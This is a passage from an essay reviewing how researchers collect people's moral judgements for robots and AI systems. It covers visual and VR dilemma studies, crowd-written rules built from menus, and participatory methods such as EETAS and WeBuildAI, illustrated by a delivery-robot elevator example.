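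- About 40 people judged dilemmas while keeping track of a series of shapes, a series of shape names, or nothing. Tracking shapes, which occupies the visual imagination, made them more willing to accept the sacrifice. Tracking names made no clear difference.
- In an online experiment with 370 people, nearly all said that they had pictured the scene. In the footbridge dilemma, they saw the one victim more vividly than the five people they could save. In a similar case where the death was only a side effect, there was no clear difference.

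The third experiment suggests that mental pictures favour the individual because people imagine the push more than the rescue. But the link between vividness and disapproval was weak (a correlation of 0.18) and explained only part of the gap between the two dilemmas.

Virtual reality seems to have the opposite effect. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) found that 10% of people who read the footbridge dilemma said they would push the man, while 63.3% of those who experienced it in virtual reality did so. These percentages are consistent with 3 and 19 people in groups of 30. The researchers suggest that virtual reality makes the bad outcome so visible that it begins to outweigh people's reluctance to push.

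These findings are compatible if people's judgements depend on which harm they see most vividly. A reader imagines the man falling, whereas a headset can also show the five people on the track. The studies weren't designed to test this explanation, though. A direct test would vary how much detail the pictures give of the one man and of the five people. The virtual-reality study also compared what people said they would do with what they did in a simulation, so the medium wasn't the only difference.

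Emotion may not be the cause either. The review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (2025) lists a study in which 40 people faced the trolley dilemma in virtual reality and in text. They chose the option that saved more lives 95% of the time in virtual reality and 76% of the time in text. People with higher physiological arousal made more utilitarian choices in that study, but fewer in another study of 293 people.

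Choices in virtual reality can also be slips, and a controller moved by mistake gives a designer no evidence of what a robot ought to do. When participants in *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality* (2021) were asked to explain their decisions, some of those who had used a headset cited error or impulse, but nobody who had answered on paper did.

### Driving dilemmas

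Choices between possible crash victims seem to depend less on the medium. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) asked people which of two obstacles a car should spare. In their first study, 85 people chose both from text and from realistic scenes viewed from the driver's seat. About half wore a headset and had roughly four seconds to respond, and the rest used an ordinary screen without a time limit. In a second study, all 93 participants wore headsets and also completed a much faster version.

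In every format, participants saved children in about 90% of cases, women in about 60% and elderly people in about 10%. The researchers conclude that the methods measure very similar things. They had already noted that classic dilemmas are designed to set a moral rule against total harm, while traffic dilemmas mostly compare victims. This difference may explain why the medium matters less here. The evidence that format makes little difference is stronger for text versus realistic scenes than for headsets versus screens, where the estimates for age were too uncertain to rule out a sizeable effect.

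The one clear exception was that participants valued elderly people more when they saw them than when they read the word "elderly". The evidence was strong in the second study and inconclusive in the first. Sütfeld and colleagues offer two explanations. The word may have distorted the judgement by reducing a person to their age, or the figures may have looked younger than intended. Some participants said they needed longer to tell elderly people from other adults in the realistic scenes, which fits the second explanation. Either way, text isn't a neutral baseline for measuring the bias of pictures.

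Participants' preferences about age also became weaker when they had only 1.2 to 1.6 seconds to answer, as one would expect if more answers were random. Four seconds seemed to be enough to avoid this.

### Where the viewer stands

The Moral Machine's drawings use a bird's-eye view, which might seem impartial because it puts the viewer in nobody's place. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) tested whether the viewpoint matters by randomly assigning 184 people to watch crashes in virtual reality as a passenger, a pedestrian or an uninvolved observer. Everyone saw both of the car's possible actions, could replay them, and then chose the more acceptable one.

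The viewpoint clearly changed verdicts in only one of the six scenes, where the car could either hit two pedestrians or drive towards a cliff edge with two people inside. Observers' odds of preferring to endanger the people in the car were about five times those of passengers. When the alternative to hitting the pedestrians was a parked van, almost everyone preferred the van. But with about 46 people per viewpoint, the study could easily have missed modest effects in the other scenes.

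Being uninvolved didn't make observers more certain. In scenes that set children against a larger number of adults, observers who preferred to endanger the adults rated their confidence at about 36 out of 100, compared with 56 to 59 among people who made the same choice from a pedestrian's perspective. Low confidence may be appropriate in a hard case, but it gives designers no reason to treat the observer's verdict as correct.

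Kallioinen and colleagues also ran an online study with 368 people and simple five-second animations. Across their experiments, people who took the pedestrian's view preferred to endanger the car's occupants instead of themselves, but showed no preference for endangering other pedestrians instead of themselves. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (2021) also found that pedestrians were more willing than passengers to sacrifice the passenger, and replicated the result. A majority from both viewpoints would still sacrifice one passenger to save two or more pedestrians.

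These experiments change the camera position and the viewer's stake at the same time. Someone looking out through the windscreen sees the cliff up close and also imagines going over it. To separate the two, researchers could show the passenger-seat view to people who know they are watching a recording of strangers. If the effect disappeared, self-interest would explain it better than the camera angle.

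### Calibrating the stimuli

Researchers can measure some of a picture's effects before they use it to collect verdicts. McCurrie, Crone and colleagues, in *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)*, built a collection of short videos of moral transgressions with published ratings, in these steps:

1. They asked 175 online workers to search YouTube for clips that matched written transgressions or definitions of moral concerns, and received 742 submissions.
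2. They kept 74 and found 19 more themselves, to cover neglected topics.
3. They had 575 Americans and Australians each rate ten clips on wrongness, arousal, clarity, weirdness and other qualities, which gave about 42 ratings per clip on each quality.
4. They removed three clips with technical faults and 21 that more than a fifth of raters considered not morally wrong, leaving 69.

With these ratings, a researcher can pick two clips that people find equally wrong and equally clear but not equally arousing. McCurrie and colleagues also suggest presenting the same clip as full video, silent video, sound only and text, to see what each channel contributes. Emotion is hard to isolate completely because the clips that people found more wrong also tended to arouse them more.

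The ratings can show that two clips are comparable, but not that a verdict on either is correct. The clips are also not much use for robots, since they show only clear human wrongdoing. A robotics team would do better to copy the procedure and first have people rate each elevator drawing for clarity, arousal and weirdness. If ratings on a five-point scale typically vary by about one point (an illustrative figure), the average from 42 raters would have a margin of error of about 0.3. With eight raters, the number who answered the elevator survey, the margin would be about 0.7, too wide to show that two drawings match.

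Not every visual detail changes the judgement. An earlier study of 111 people reported that a black-and-white background made moral verdicts more extreme. In *"Black-and-White" thinking*, Vezirian, Sarda and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with samples of 215, 365 and 8,602 people and found no effect in any of them. Amit and Greene's experiment with shapes had only about 40 participants, so it also needs a larger replication before anyone bases a design on it.

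### A face and a wheelchair at the elevator

Suppose the robot arrives with urgent mail. One group of respondents sees a woman drawn from the shoulders up, while another sees the whole scene, including her wheelchair. More people in the second group say the robot should yield. The difference could be a bias, or the first drawing could have left out something important.

The picture arguably gives respondents relevant information, because the wheelchair affects how much waiting would inconvenience her. If the next elevator is crowded, she may not fit, and she can't take the stairs. Respondents who don't see the wheelchair probably assume that she can walk, so they are judging a different case. Written descriptions have a similar problem. *Goodness behind a wheel* (2026) notes that people interpret them differently depending on their background knowledge, language skills and culture.

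The drawing may bias people's judgement by arousing pity that has little to do with the decision. The person shown may be in no hurry, and she may not want a robot to single her out. The drawing also leaves out the recipient of the mail. If an urgent parcel contains medicine, the drawing makes her short wait vivid but doesn't show the more serious harm to the recipient.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the words and the drawing independently and assigning respondents at random to one of four versions. The table gives illustrative shares of respondents who say the robot should yield.

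| | Text doesn't mention the wheelchair | Text mentions the wheelchair |
|---|---|---|
| Woman drawn from the shoulders up | 30% | 50% |
| Wheelchair visible | 50% | 54% |

In this example, the words alone add 20 points, and the drawing adds only 4 for people who have already read about the wheelchair, so the drawing mostly works by supplying that fact. If the last figure were 70%, the drawing would add 20 points even for people who knew the fact, and vividness would be a likelier explanation. Gros and colleagues' results hint that pictures can have this kind of additional effect. Both of their groups read a description, but the average vulnerability rating in the non-critical scene about disability was 3.28 with the drawing and 3.72 with the animation.

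Even then, the drawing might simply have helped people understand what the fact implies. Researchers should therefore also ask participants how much trouble the wait would cause her. If both groups give the same estimate but those who saw the wheelchair still favour yielding more often, emotion is the better explanation. The study also needs enough participants. About 90 per version would usually be enough to detect a difference between 30% and 50%, but detecting one between 50% and 54% takes about 2,400 per version.

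Everyone has a face, so showing the woman's adds no relevant fact unless her expression conveys something, such as pain. If respondents favour her more when they can see a neutral face, their answers are biased, and a robot programmed with them could treat the same person differently depending on which way she was facing. But if a pained expression changes the verdict about as much as adding the words "she is in pain" to a drawing of her from behind, the face has supplied information.

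These tests can show why a verdict changed, but not whether the wheelchair *ought* to count. One respondent may think every minute of waiting matters equally, while another may think the robot owes more to people who can't take the stairs. Researchers could show people both drawings together and ask whether the robot should treat the two cases differently. I expect most people to say yes about the wheelchair and no about the face, but some may say no to both because equal treatment sounds fairer.

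### Precautions

No single format is best for every case. The evidence supports a few precautions:

- Assign people to formats at random and during the same period. If the preferred action changes with the format, treat the case as unsettled and don't average the answers.
- State the important facts in words beside the picture, including how likely harm is, and ask respondents what they think will happen before asking what the robot should do.
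- Draw everyone who stands to lose in similar detail. At the elevator, this could mean adding a panel that shows the person waiting for the mail.
- Collect answers from the viewpoint of each affected party and report them separately, because a single average depends on how many people happened to see each view.
- Let people replay the scene, take their time and correct a mistaken click.
- Leave out faces, clothes and other details that the robot should ignore, or vary them at random so that they don't favour one action.
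- Start with a simple drawing, and pay for animation or virtual reality only when movement, distance or timing is hard to convey in a still picture.

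## Writing rules through a visual interface

People can write rules that cover many states at once instead of judging pictures one at a time. An *authored rule* is a statement, put together by the person making the judgement, that permits or forbids an action wherever some condition holds. The rule "The robot may refuse to yield only if the mail is urgent" permits refusing in six of the twelve elevator states and forbids it in the other six. Judging each state separately would take twelve verdicts.

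Writing rules instead of judging each case saves more as the system grows. Mandel, Best and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Keep It Safe*, built menus that let people write such rules without programming. They tested the menus on Riddle Books, an educational game in which children turn maths word problems into diagrams. Education experts had written about 100 hints for the game, and a child could ask for help in about 540 states, so there were roughly 54,000 pairs of state and hint. At the rates the researchers paid online workers, one verdict on every pair would cost about $7,200, while one rule for every hint would cost about $90. Mandel, Best and colleagues (2020), in *Using the Crowd to Prevent Harmful AI Behavior*, added an experiment on how far ahead people look when they judge harm.

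### What the crowd has to supply

Both papers start from a function, C(s,a), which is true if action a is acceptable in state s and false if it isn't. Nobody can look this function up, so people supply an approximation, Ĉ(s,a), and the machine takes only actions for which Ĉ is true.

If the approximation Ĉ is true where C is false, the machine may do something harmful. If Ĉ is false where C is true, the machine passes up an acceptable action. The first mistake is usually worse, so Mandel and colleagues aim mainly for *precision*, the share of actions marked acceptable that are acceptable. Their second aim is *coverage*, the share of acceptable actions that people mark as such.

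Suppose that 30 of the elevator's 48 state-action pairs are acceptable. A cautious author who approves ten pairs, all of them acceptable, has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 33%. A generous author who approves 36 pairs, including all 30 acceptable ones, has a coverage of 100% and a precision of 83%, but her robot is allowed to do six things it shouldn't.

Precision can't be the only aim, because anyone can reach 100% by approving a single obvious case. Riddle Books had tried something similar by showing each new hint only in the exact state its author had written it for. The results were poor, probably because the system had too little freedom.

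Putting precision first also assumes that the machine can safely do nothing. A child loses little if a hint doesn't appear. When the robot at the elevator was carrying urgent mail, however, the survey's respondents liked doing nothing the least of its possible behaviours. Very cautious rules could forbid every other action and leave the robot with only that one. A designer who relies on precision should therefore choose a fallback action for every state and have people judge that action too. Precision also counts every error equally, so a rude remark lowers it as much as a broken leg.

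### A sentence built from menus

The author of a rule works on one action at a time, in these steps:

1. The screen shows the action, along with a state in which experts already know it is acceptable.
2. The sentence begins "The action applies to", and the author picks "all states", "no states" or "a state if".
3. After "a state if", the author picks a subject, such as "the mail". The next menu lists only the conditions that make sense for that subject, such as "is urgent" and "is not urgent".
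4. The author can add further conditions with AND or OR.
5. A button brings up a picture of one state that the rule includes and one that it excludes. The author can ask for more pictures, change the sentence or move on to the next action.

Logicians call these conditions *predicates*. A programmer would write one as "isOpen(doorSix)", with the condition first. The menus put the subject first, so the rule reads as an English sentence, "door six is open".

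Brackets are harder, because a rule such as "The mail is urgent AND the person is empty-handed OR the person is still waiting" can mean two different things. Four conditions allow five arrangements of brackets, and ten conditions allow 4,862. Mandel and colleagues replaced the choice among all these arrangements with a series of two-way choices. As soon as the person writing the rule uses the first AND or OR, the interface puts brackets around the expression. It then offers two slots for the next AND or OR. The slot just inside the innermost closing bracket attaches the new condition to the last condition alone, and the slot just outside that bracket attaches it to the whole bracketed group.

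Suppose an author thinks that urgent mail entitles the robot to refuse to yield, unless that means turning out someone who is already inside and has a heavy load or a wheelchair. She picks "the mail is urgent", then AND, then "the person is empty-handed". If she now picks OR in the inner slot, she gets the rule she wants:

(the mail is urgent AND (the person is empty-handed OR the person is still waiting))

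With the outer slot, she would get:

((the mail is urgent AND the person is empty-handed) OR the person is still waiting)

The first rule permits the robot to refuse in four states. The second also permits this in three more, in which the mail is ordinary and the person is waiting. In those three, the robot would push ahead and announce urgent mail it doesn't have. If the first rule is right, the second has a precision of four in seven, or 57%.

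The author can catch such a slip by looking at the pictures. If the interface draws permitted states at random, the author has a 43% chance of seeing one of the three mistakes in the first picture, and about an 81% chance of seeing at least one in the first three. Rare mistakes are much harder to find this way. If a rule is wrong in 1% of the states it permits, the author needs about 69 pictures for an even chance of seeing a mistake.

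### Why two slots are enough

Mandel and colleagues prove that, apart from a limit on length, an author can build any Boolean function of the available predicates, which means any rule whose answer depends only on which predicates are true. This holds even though the two slots produce only 256 of the 4,862 arrangements of ten conditions.

The proof uses a standard form. To state any such rule, one can list the combinations of conditions under which the action is acceptable. Each combination is a *clause* of conditions joined by AND, and OR joins the clauses to each other. The elevator rule becomes "(urgent AND empty-handed) OR (urgent AND waiting)". Authors never need a separate NOT, because the menus list each predicate alongside its negative. It is then enough to show that the slots can build any such list, one condition at a time:

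- To start a new clause, the author picks OR in the outer slot, which leaves the previous clause closed.
- To add a second condition to a clause, the author picks AND in the inner slot. This opens a bracket just before the clause's first condition. (In the very first clause, the interface adds this bracket by itself.)
- To add a third or later condition, the author picks AND in the outer slot. The clause already has its own brackets, so the new condition joins all of it.

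After every step, the latest clause either is a single condition or has exactly one closing bracket of its own after its last condition. The same moves are therefore available again, so by induction the author can continue indefinitely.

This is a neat result, but it shows only that there is a way to write every rule that uses the predicates on the menu. It doesn't show whether people find it. If the menu has no entry for "the person is in pain", no arrangement of brackets will let anyone write a rule about pain.

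### How far ahead people look

An action can be harmless in itself and still lead to harm. A self-driving car that brakes hard on a motorway may avoid an obstacle and then be unable to escape a crash with the cars behind it. Mandel and colleagues distinguish three things people might mean when they call an action harmful:

- *immediate* harm, which follows directly from the action;
- *next-action* harm, which happens before the machine gets another choice;
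- *long-term* harm, which the machine can't avoid whatever it chooses afterwards.

If people judge only immediate harm, a machine that obeys their rules can reach a state where every remaining option is bad. To find out whether people do this, the researchers built CarefulCar, a game in which players steer a car around roadblocks. After three practice levels, 299 online workers said whether a suggested move was safe in each of eight situations. Six situations have a definite answer under each of the three notions. The other two involve patches of ice that spin the car in a random direction.

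The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. In the first, wrongly answering "safe" would harm only the imaginary car. In the second, the participant would lose five cents of a bonus. In the third, the researchers falsely told participants that the next worker would suffer. In these groups, 45%, 44% and 40% of participants, respectively, gave answers that matched the long-term notion on all six questions. At most 5% matched the next-action notion, and nobody matched the immediate one.

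The long-term notion clearly describes people best, but more than half of them departed from it at least once, mostly on one question. Only 3% to 6% called a move safe when it led to a square from which every direction ended in a crash, but 40% to 51% did when such a square lay one choice further on. This sharp drop in foresight is worrying for a system that makes thousands of choices in a row, and the researchers acknowledge that long sequences may be too demanding.

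In the ice questions, one move carried a 25% chance of a crash, and between 25% and 39% of each group called it safe. Another carried about a twentieth of that risk, 1.2%, yet no more than 46% called it safe. Some participants may have taken "safe" to mean free of all risk. Almost nothing a robot does meets that standard, so a designer would do better to ask whether the risk is acceptable.

### Checks on single verdicts

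The researchers ran four experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the first three with single cases. Workers saw a child's diagram and a hint, and said whether the hint applied. This takes some thought because a hint about six flying cats, for example, doesn't apply if the child has already drawn a block for them. The papers' first author then judged whether the "yes" answers were correct, without seeing which version of the task they came from.

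The basic version included one *gold question*, a question whose answer the researchers already know. The answer was always "yes", since they knew at least one suitable state for every hint, and they excluded anyone who said "no". A worker who says "yes" to everything passes this test. Experts usually fix this by preparing questions with the answer "no", which takes time. Mandel and colleagues invented a quicker method, *fake gold*. Among the real hints they included an obviously absurd one addressed to the worker, such as a message of encouragement about how few questions remained. It could never help a child with a diagram, so a "yes" showed that the worker wasn't paying attention.

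The table gives the main results, including those of the fourth experiment, which compared single cases with rules.

| Experiment | Version of the task | "Yes" results | Workers behind them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | 37 | 5 | 27% |
| 1 | Longer tutorial | 28 | 6 | 25% |
| 1 | Fake gold | 9 | 6 | 61% |
| 2 | Fake gold | 23 | 14 | 30% |
| 2 | Fake gold, explain each "yes" | 15 | 9 | 87% |
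| 3 | Fake gold, explain each "yes" | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| 3 | Fake gold, explain every answer | 37 | 17 | 45% |
| 4 | Fake gold | 269 | 26 | 24% |
| 4 | Rules | 1,246 | 7 | 41% |

The large apparent improvement from fake gold in the first experiment (p = .047) rests on nine answers. Nine answers can give 61% only if the judge awarded half marks, and the reported p-value fits six correct answers. With five, it would have been about .13. Later experiments with the same check scored 30% and 24%, close to the basic version's earlier score. The researchers suspected that bots had lowered the quality of work by the fourth experiment. Fake gold may well catch careless workers, but these data don't show that it makes the remaining answers reliable.

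Requiring an explanation has better support. Workers had to justify a "yes" in at least eight words but could answer "no" without explanation. In the second experiment, 87% of answers were correct with this version, against 30% with fake gold alone (p < .01). The third experiment compared it with a version in which workers had to explain every answer. The one-sided version did better, with 73% correct against 45%, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .12, even with the more lenient one-tailed test). Across the two experiments, the one-sided version produced 21 correct answers out of 26, or 81%. The 95% interval runs from about 62% to 91%, and would be wider if it accounted for several answers coming from the same worker.

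Part of the effect comes from making "no" the easy answer. Workers said "yes" 10.3% of the time when only "yes" needed a justification, and 32.5% of the time when both answers did. Out of roughly 110 answers in each version, requiring a justification only for "yes" produced about eight correct approvals and three wrong ones, while requiring one for both answers produced about 17 correct and 20 wrong. Requiring it only for "yes" is clearly better for a system that mustn't mislead children.

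The same device would be harder to defend in a moral survey. If people at the elevator have to write a sentence whenever they permit the robot to do something, they will probably permit less, and some of the prohibitions will reflect the effort of typing rather than a moral view. Researchers can check whether the extra caution removed mistakes from a hint, but on a disputed moral question they can't distinguish it from a stricter morality.

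### Rules against cases at equal cost

The fourth experiment spent almost the same amount on both methods, $108.60 on 30 rule-writing tasks and $108.81 on 117 case-by-case tasks. Rules had higher precision (p = .02) and marked 4.6 times as many pairs as acceptable. Both papers call this difference an order of magnitude, which overstates it. If the judged samples are typical, rules yielded about 510 correct approvals at roughly $0.21 each, and cases yielded about 65 at roughly $1.68 each.

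The same figures also imply about 735 wrong approvals from rules and 204 from cases, since a rule applies mistakes as widely as good judgement. A game that chose at random among the approved hints would give an unsuitable one 59% of the time. *Let's Keep It Safe* says that even constraints with a precision of 73% to 87% aren't quite ready for use, and suggests that experts could confirm the crowd's constraints instead of writing their own. This would still save effort, but it would give experts back much of the control that the method was meant to share.

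The comparison is also weaker than the p-value suggests. The rule results come from only seven workers. Each could do at most three tasks, which contained eleven real rules in all, so the 1,246 results come from at most 77 rules. The test treats these results as independent, although one bad rule could cause dozens of errors. Workers also chose which kind of task to take, so those who wrote rules may have been more diligent. And the researchers compared rules only with the fake-gold version of the case-by-case task, although they had already found that explanations worked much better. Seven people wrote rules that did better than a weak version of the case-by-case task, at low cost, but it remains open whether rules beat single verdicts with explanations.

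The first author was also the only judge. Judging the answers without seeing their conditions guarded against favouring one version over another, but not against a consistent error about which hints suit which diagrams. A second judge might have revealed such an error.

### Who writes the menu

Mandel and colleagues criticise the Moral Machine because its designers simplified the problem and so shaped the answers. Their interface reduces this influence by drawing states from real games, but its menus bring some of it back. The researchers wrote eight predicates for Riddle Books, and even in this small domain some rules, such as those about where a bar sits in the diagram, couldn't be stated exactly.

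The menu's contents matter more when the rules are about people. The 2020 paper sketches a version for Facebook, prompted by the case of a mother who kept seeing advertisements for baby products after a stillbirth. Its sample rule shows an advertisement to women whose recent posts have drawn few sad reactions. That would have spared this mother, who had announced her loss, but it wouldn't protect a woman who had told nobody. Protecting her would require a predicate that identifies her, and she might reasonably prefer that Facebook didn't have one.

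The researchers don't expect menus to cover everything. They recommend that people who can't express a limit choose "no states", and the designers can then go back to single cases for that action. This is sensible, but the researchers' filter excluded anyone whose rule left out the state that experts knew to be acceptable, which a "no states" rule always does. That answer was wrong in the hint task, but at the elevator someone may sincerely believe that a robot should never order a person out, and the filter would discard their answer.

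The difficulty comes from the function C(s,a). Whether a maths hint fits a diagram is a matter of fact, so one careful judge can estimate precision. When people disagree about whether urgent mail justifies refusing to yield, there is no agreed answer to check against, and "really acceptable" needs some other standard. The 2020 paper describes its task as hard to understand but clear-cut and the Moral Machine's as easy to understand but controversial, and it leaves problems that are both hard and controversial to future work. It also says that when the question is contested, real stakeholders, such as parents and teachers, should replace anonymous workers.

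### Later tools

One possible standard for a rule is its author's own judgement. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked 37 people without programming experience to build filters for YouTube comments on gun control. Each person first sorted 100 comments into those to keep and those to remove. They then spent 15 minutes on each of three methods: labelling examples, writing rules from menus and word lists, and describing unwanted comments in plain language to a large language model (LLM). The researchers scored each filter against its author's own 100 answers, so the scores didn't depend on whose views on gun control were right. The same test could be used in the elevator case, where a rule would fail if it contradicted its author's verdicts on a dozen pictures.

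Rules had about 10 percentage points higher precision than labels, and didn't differ clearly in precision from plain-language descriptions. Precision here is the share of removed comments that the filter's creator wanted removed, so low precision means losing harmless comments. Recall is the share of unwanted comments that the filter catches, so low recall means letting unwanted comments through, which is the dangerous mistake. Descriptions had 23 points higher recall than rules. People wanted to remove about 35 of their 100 comments on average, so descriptions caught about eight more unwanted comments than rules did.

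None of the three methods let people improve precision much over time. Participants kept adding new categories of unwanted comments and seldom narrowed existing ones, which many found more tiring than adding them. One participant, who wanted to remove personal attacks on organisations, joined a list of words for attacks and a list of words for organisations with AND. The rule also caught comments that mentioned an organisation but attacked someone else. A menu can express any combination of its predicates, but this one had no predicate for whom the attack was aimed at. Participants preferred different methods. Labels suited people who could recognise unwanted comments on sight, rules suited specific topics, and descriptions suited broad but clear preferences.

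Rule editors still use menus as well as plain language. *HEPHA* (2025) describes an editor in which users drag conditions, negations and ORs together to make rules for labelling images. In *Editable XAI* (2026), users build rules from a list of attributes, an AI suggests improvements, and the users then try to predict what the rules will do in particular cases. Asking for a prediction is a stricter check than showing a picture, because users who guess wrong learn that they have misunderstood their own rule.

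Some newer interfaces are for robots. In tests of *AnyUser* (2026), 32 people, including older adults, gave a household robot its task by sketching arrows and rectangles on a camera view. *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026) combines a graphical editor for robot programs with an AI assistant. People did better with the full assistant than without it, though experience still helped, and one participant found it easier to solve the problem themselves than to repair the AI's attempt. Both tools were designed for specifying what a robot should do rather than what it must not do, although a sketched rectangle would be a natural way to mark where the delivery robot must not stop.

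*Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed recent tool for groups without technical training. It lets members of online communities write rules for a chatbot in plain language. Each rule has a trigger and an action. One group's bot answered angry messages like a cowboy calming his horse. Over five days, 31 people in six communities put 69 rules into use.

Botender's main advance is creating examples to expose problems in a rule, because random pictures rarely reveal a rare mistake. It searches the rule for wording that is ambiguous, too narrow or likely to have unwelcome effects on the community, writes cases that bring out the problem, and shows the five most provocative. For a rule about "urgent" mail, it might describe a sender who marks every letter urgent. In a test, 90 people rated these cases higher than ordinary ones both for revealing how to improve a rule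 (4.1 against 3.5) and for showing where people might disagree (3.9 against 3.2). The researchers had chosen the rules, so the test doesn't show that Botender helps people write better ones.

A sentence built from menus has one meaning, and a program can apply it exactly. A sentence in ordinary language is easier to write, but an LLM has to interpret it each time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this as a choice between unreliable policies and formal languages that people can't use, and proposes translating the policies into formal languages. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) presents software that does this with an LLM and produces formally verified rules. *AutoSpec* (2026) instead starts from experts' rules and revises them when users mark individual actions as safe or unsafe.

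Translating a lay author's rule into a formal one shifts the risk of error to the translation, where she can't detect mistakes because she can't read the formal rule. But she can look at a picture of the robot refusing to yield to a man with a heavy box and say whether her rule should allow that. The pictures of included and excluded states may therefore be more useful than the menus they came with, provided they show borderline cases as well as typical ones.

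## Co-creation: letting participants shape the options and the values

When people choose from a menu of rules, they can use only the conditions and actions that someone else put on it. *Co-creation* is elicitation in which participants can change the question, the options or the terms of the answer (the values, conditions and categories they have to use), and their changes reach the specification. The Moral Machine's Design mode does not meet this definition because the published results left out the dilemmas that visitors invented there.

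The elevator survey fails it too, because its respondents couldn't suggest that the robot call ahead for an empty elevator, add a condition about who was waiting for the mail, or ask why the building needed a robot that couldn't share an elevator.

| Method | Can participants change the question? | The options? | The terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling | No | No | No |
| Annotation | No | No | No |
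| Writing rules from menus | Partly, by choosing which states to group | No | Partly, by combining conditions but not adding any |
| Writing rules in plain language | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deliberating on a fixed proposal | No | No | No |

Deliberation becomes co-creation only if the group may amend the proposal. A jury, for example, can't rewrite the charge, even if it argues for days and every member changes their mind.

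Letting participants change the behaviours or conditions makes their answers harder to compare. A fifth behaviour would raise the number of possible elevator programs from about 17 million to 244 million. Adding a yes-or-no condition instead, such as whether the recipient needs the mail for medical reasons, would double the states to 24 and raise the number of programs to about 281 trillion. If someone proposes that condition after half the group has answered, nobody knows what the earlier respondents assumed about the mail, so they have to answer again. A poll avoids this problem, which is a good reason to use one when the options are already settled.

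### Trading principles with blocks and bars

Menon, Carta and Foerster (2022), in *EETAS*, describe a workshop in which teams work out which ethical trade-offs they would accept from a proposed robot. The full procedure has four steps:

1. The developers describe the robot in plain words.
2. Teams of four to ten people receive cards with principles such as "System obeys human commands" and "System maintains data privacy". They discard the irrelevant ones and write others on blank cards.
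3. Each team invents scenarios in which principles conflict. For example, a user tells the robot not to remind them about their medication today, which sets obedience against long-term health. Guidewords borrowed from industrial hazard analysis, such as "too much" and "unequally", help the team find conflicts.
4. Teams swap scenarios and look for conditions under which they would accept different outcomes, such as telling users beforehand how the robot behaves.

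A physical model, which the researchers compare to the stacking game Jenga, helps with the last two steps. A solid block represents the robot, and each sliding bar in it represents two competing principles. Participants can join bars when one principle is in several trade-offs, for example when privacy competes with both security and explaining decisions. To separate the bars again, they must name a design requirement that would let developers settle the two trade-offs independently. The rule is clever because it turns a vague wish to have everything into a request that an engineer can answer.

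In this form, EETAS lets participants change almost everything, but the pilot was much more restricted. Fewer than 20 people took part, and most of the reported percentages fit a group of 14. They were hardly lay people, since 93% had a background in design and 43% in robotics. To save time, the researchers described the robot themselves, left out the guidewords, and told teams to use eight fixed principles. Participants could therefore invent scenarios and set limits, but not add values.

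Participants reported that they understood ethical trade-offs better after the workshop. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average rose from 2.6 to 3.8 among people without a robotics background and from 3.4 to 4.2 among people with one. These are self-ratings without a comparison group, and people who have just given their time to a workshop are likely to say they learned something. Participants also ranked the eight principles before and after, which could show whether the discussion changed anyone's priorities, but the published results don't include the rankings.

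Teams used the model for 45% of the time they spent inventing scenarios, but hardly at all when they decided which trade-offs to accept. The pilot therefore supports using the model to start a discussion, but not to reach or record an agreement. Nobody built a robot from the results, and Menon and colleagues present the influence on design as a hypothesis, which they planned to test with a real prototype.

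In *Improving Public Engagement with Ethical Complexities of Assistive Robots*, Menon, Carta and colleagues add a scoring system that penalises firm moral convictions, which designers need to write constraints. For each valid scenario, a team gets two points for agreeing on a preferred behaviour and three more for finding feasible conditions under which it would accept a different one. A team that thinks a robot must never deceive a patient therefore gets three fewer points than a team that finds an exception.

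The same researchers built a digital version for people who can't or won't attend a workshop. Users watch five short films of a robot and adjust sliders to show how it should balance the principles in each. In one film, the robot tries to persuade a user to have a medical examination by falsely claiming that others have agreed to one. Fewer than 20 people tried the tool, and 80% found it very or somewhat easy to use. Users had no say in the scenarios or principles, so this version is closer to a poll, as Menon and colleagues more or less acknowledge. But the workshop teams created or inspired the scenarios, and it seems sensible for a small group to create the cases and a larger one to judge them.

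### Models that vote for their makers

EETAS leaves developers with notes and a set of bars, while *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) got much closer to a working system. Its case study was 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers carry donated food to organisations such as food pantries. Someone has to choose where each donation goes from hundreds of possible recipients.

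*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which describes an earlier stage of the project, puts the number of participants at a few dozen. They represented donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and the non-profit's own staff. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients and said which should get the donation. Many answered up to 100 of these questions. Software then built a model of each person's priorities, which the person could inspect. For a new donation, every model ranks the possible recipients. The Borda rule, which awards points for each place in a ranking, then combines the rankings into one (*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, 2026).

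*WeBuildAI* reports that participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs. The models' roughly 90% accuracy in predicting people's comparisons is better evidence. Accuracy matters because the models vote on many choices that participants never considered. If there were 200 possible recipients, for example, there would be 19,900 pairs, and 100 answers would cover about 0.5% of them. If the remaining errors are random, they will partly cancel out when dozens of models vote. But if the software leaves out something that most stakeholders care about, the models will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and adding more voters won't correct the error.

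*WeBuildAI* also reports that participation made both the procedure and the distribution of food fairer, taught participants about algorithms, and helped to reveal inconsistencies in how people at the organisation had been making decisions. This last benefit may be underrated, since people who have to state their priorities can discover that they haven't been following them.

In the elevator example, this method could give the person waiting for the mail a vote even when they aren't there. They could train a model once, and the system would use it in every later decision, alongside the models of wheelchair users, other visitors and the building's staff. But a pairwise comparison lets participants control only the priorities. A volunteer who thinks donors should choose the recipients themselves can't express that by picking one pantry over another.

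### The moral graph

People who care about similar things can still have conflicting priorities. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes an attempt to find the values behind people's opinions and let participants decide how those values fit together. The aim was to guide the behaviour of AI chatbots, but much of the method would work for a robot.

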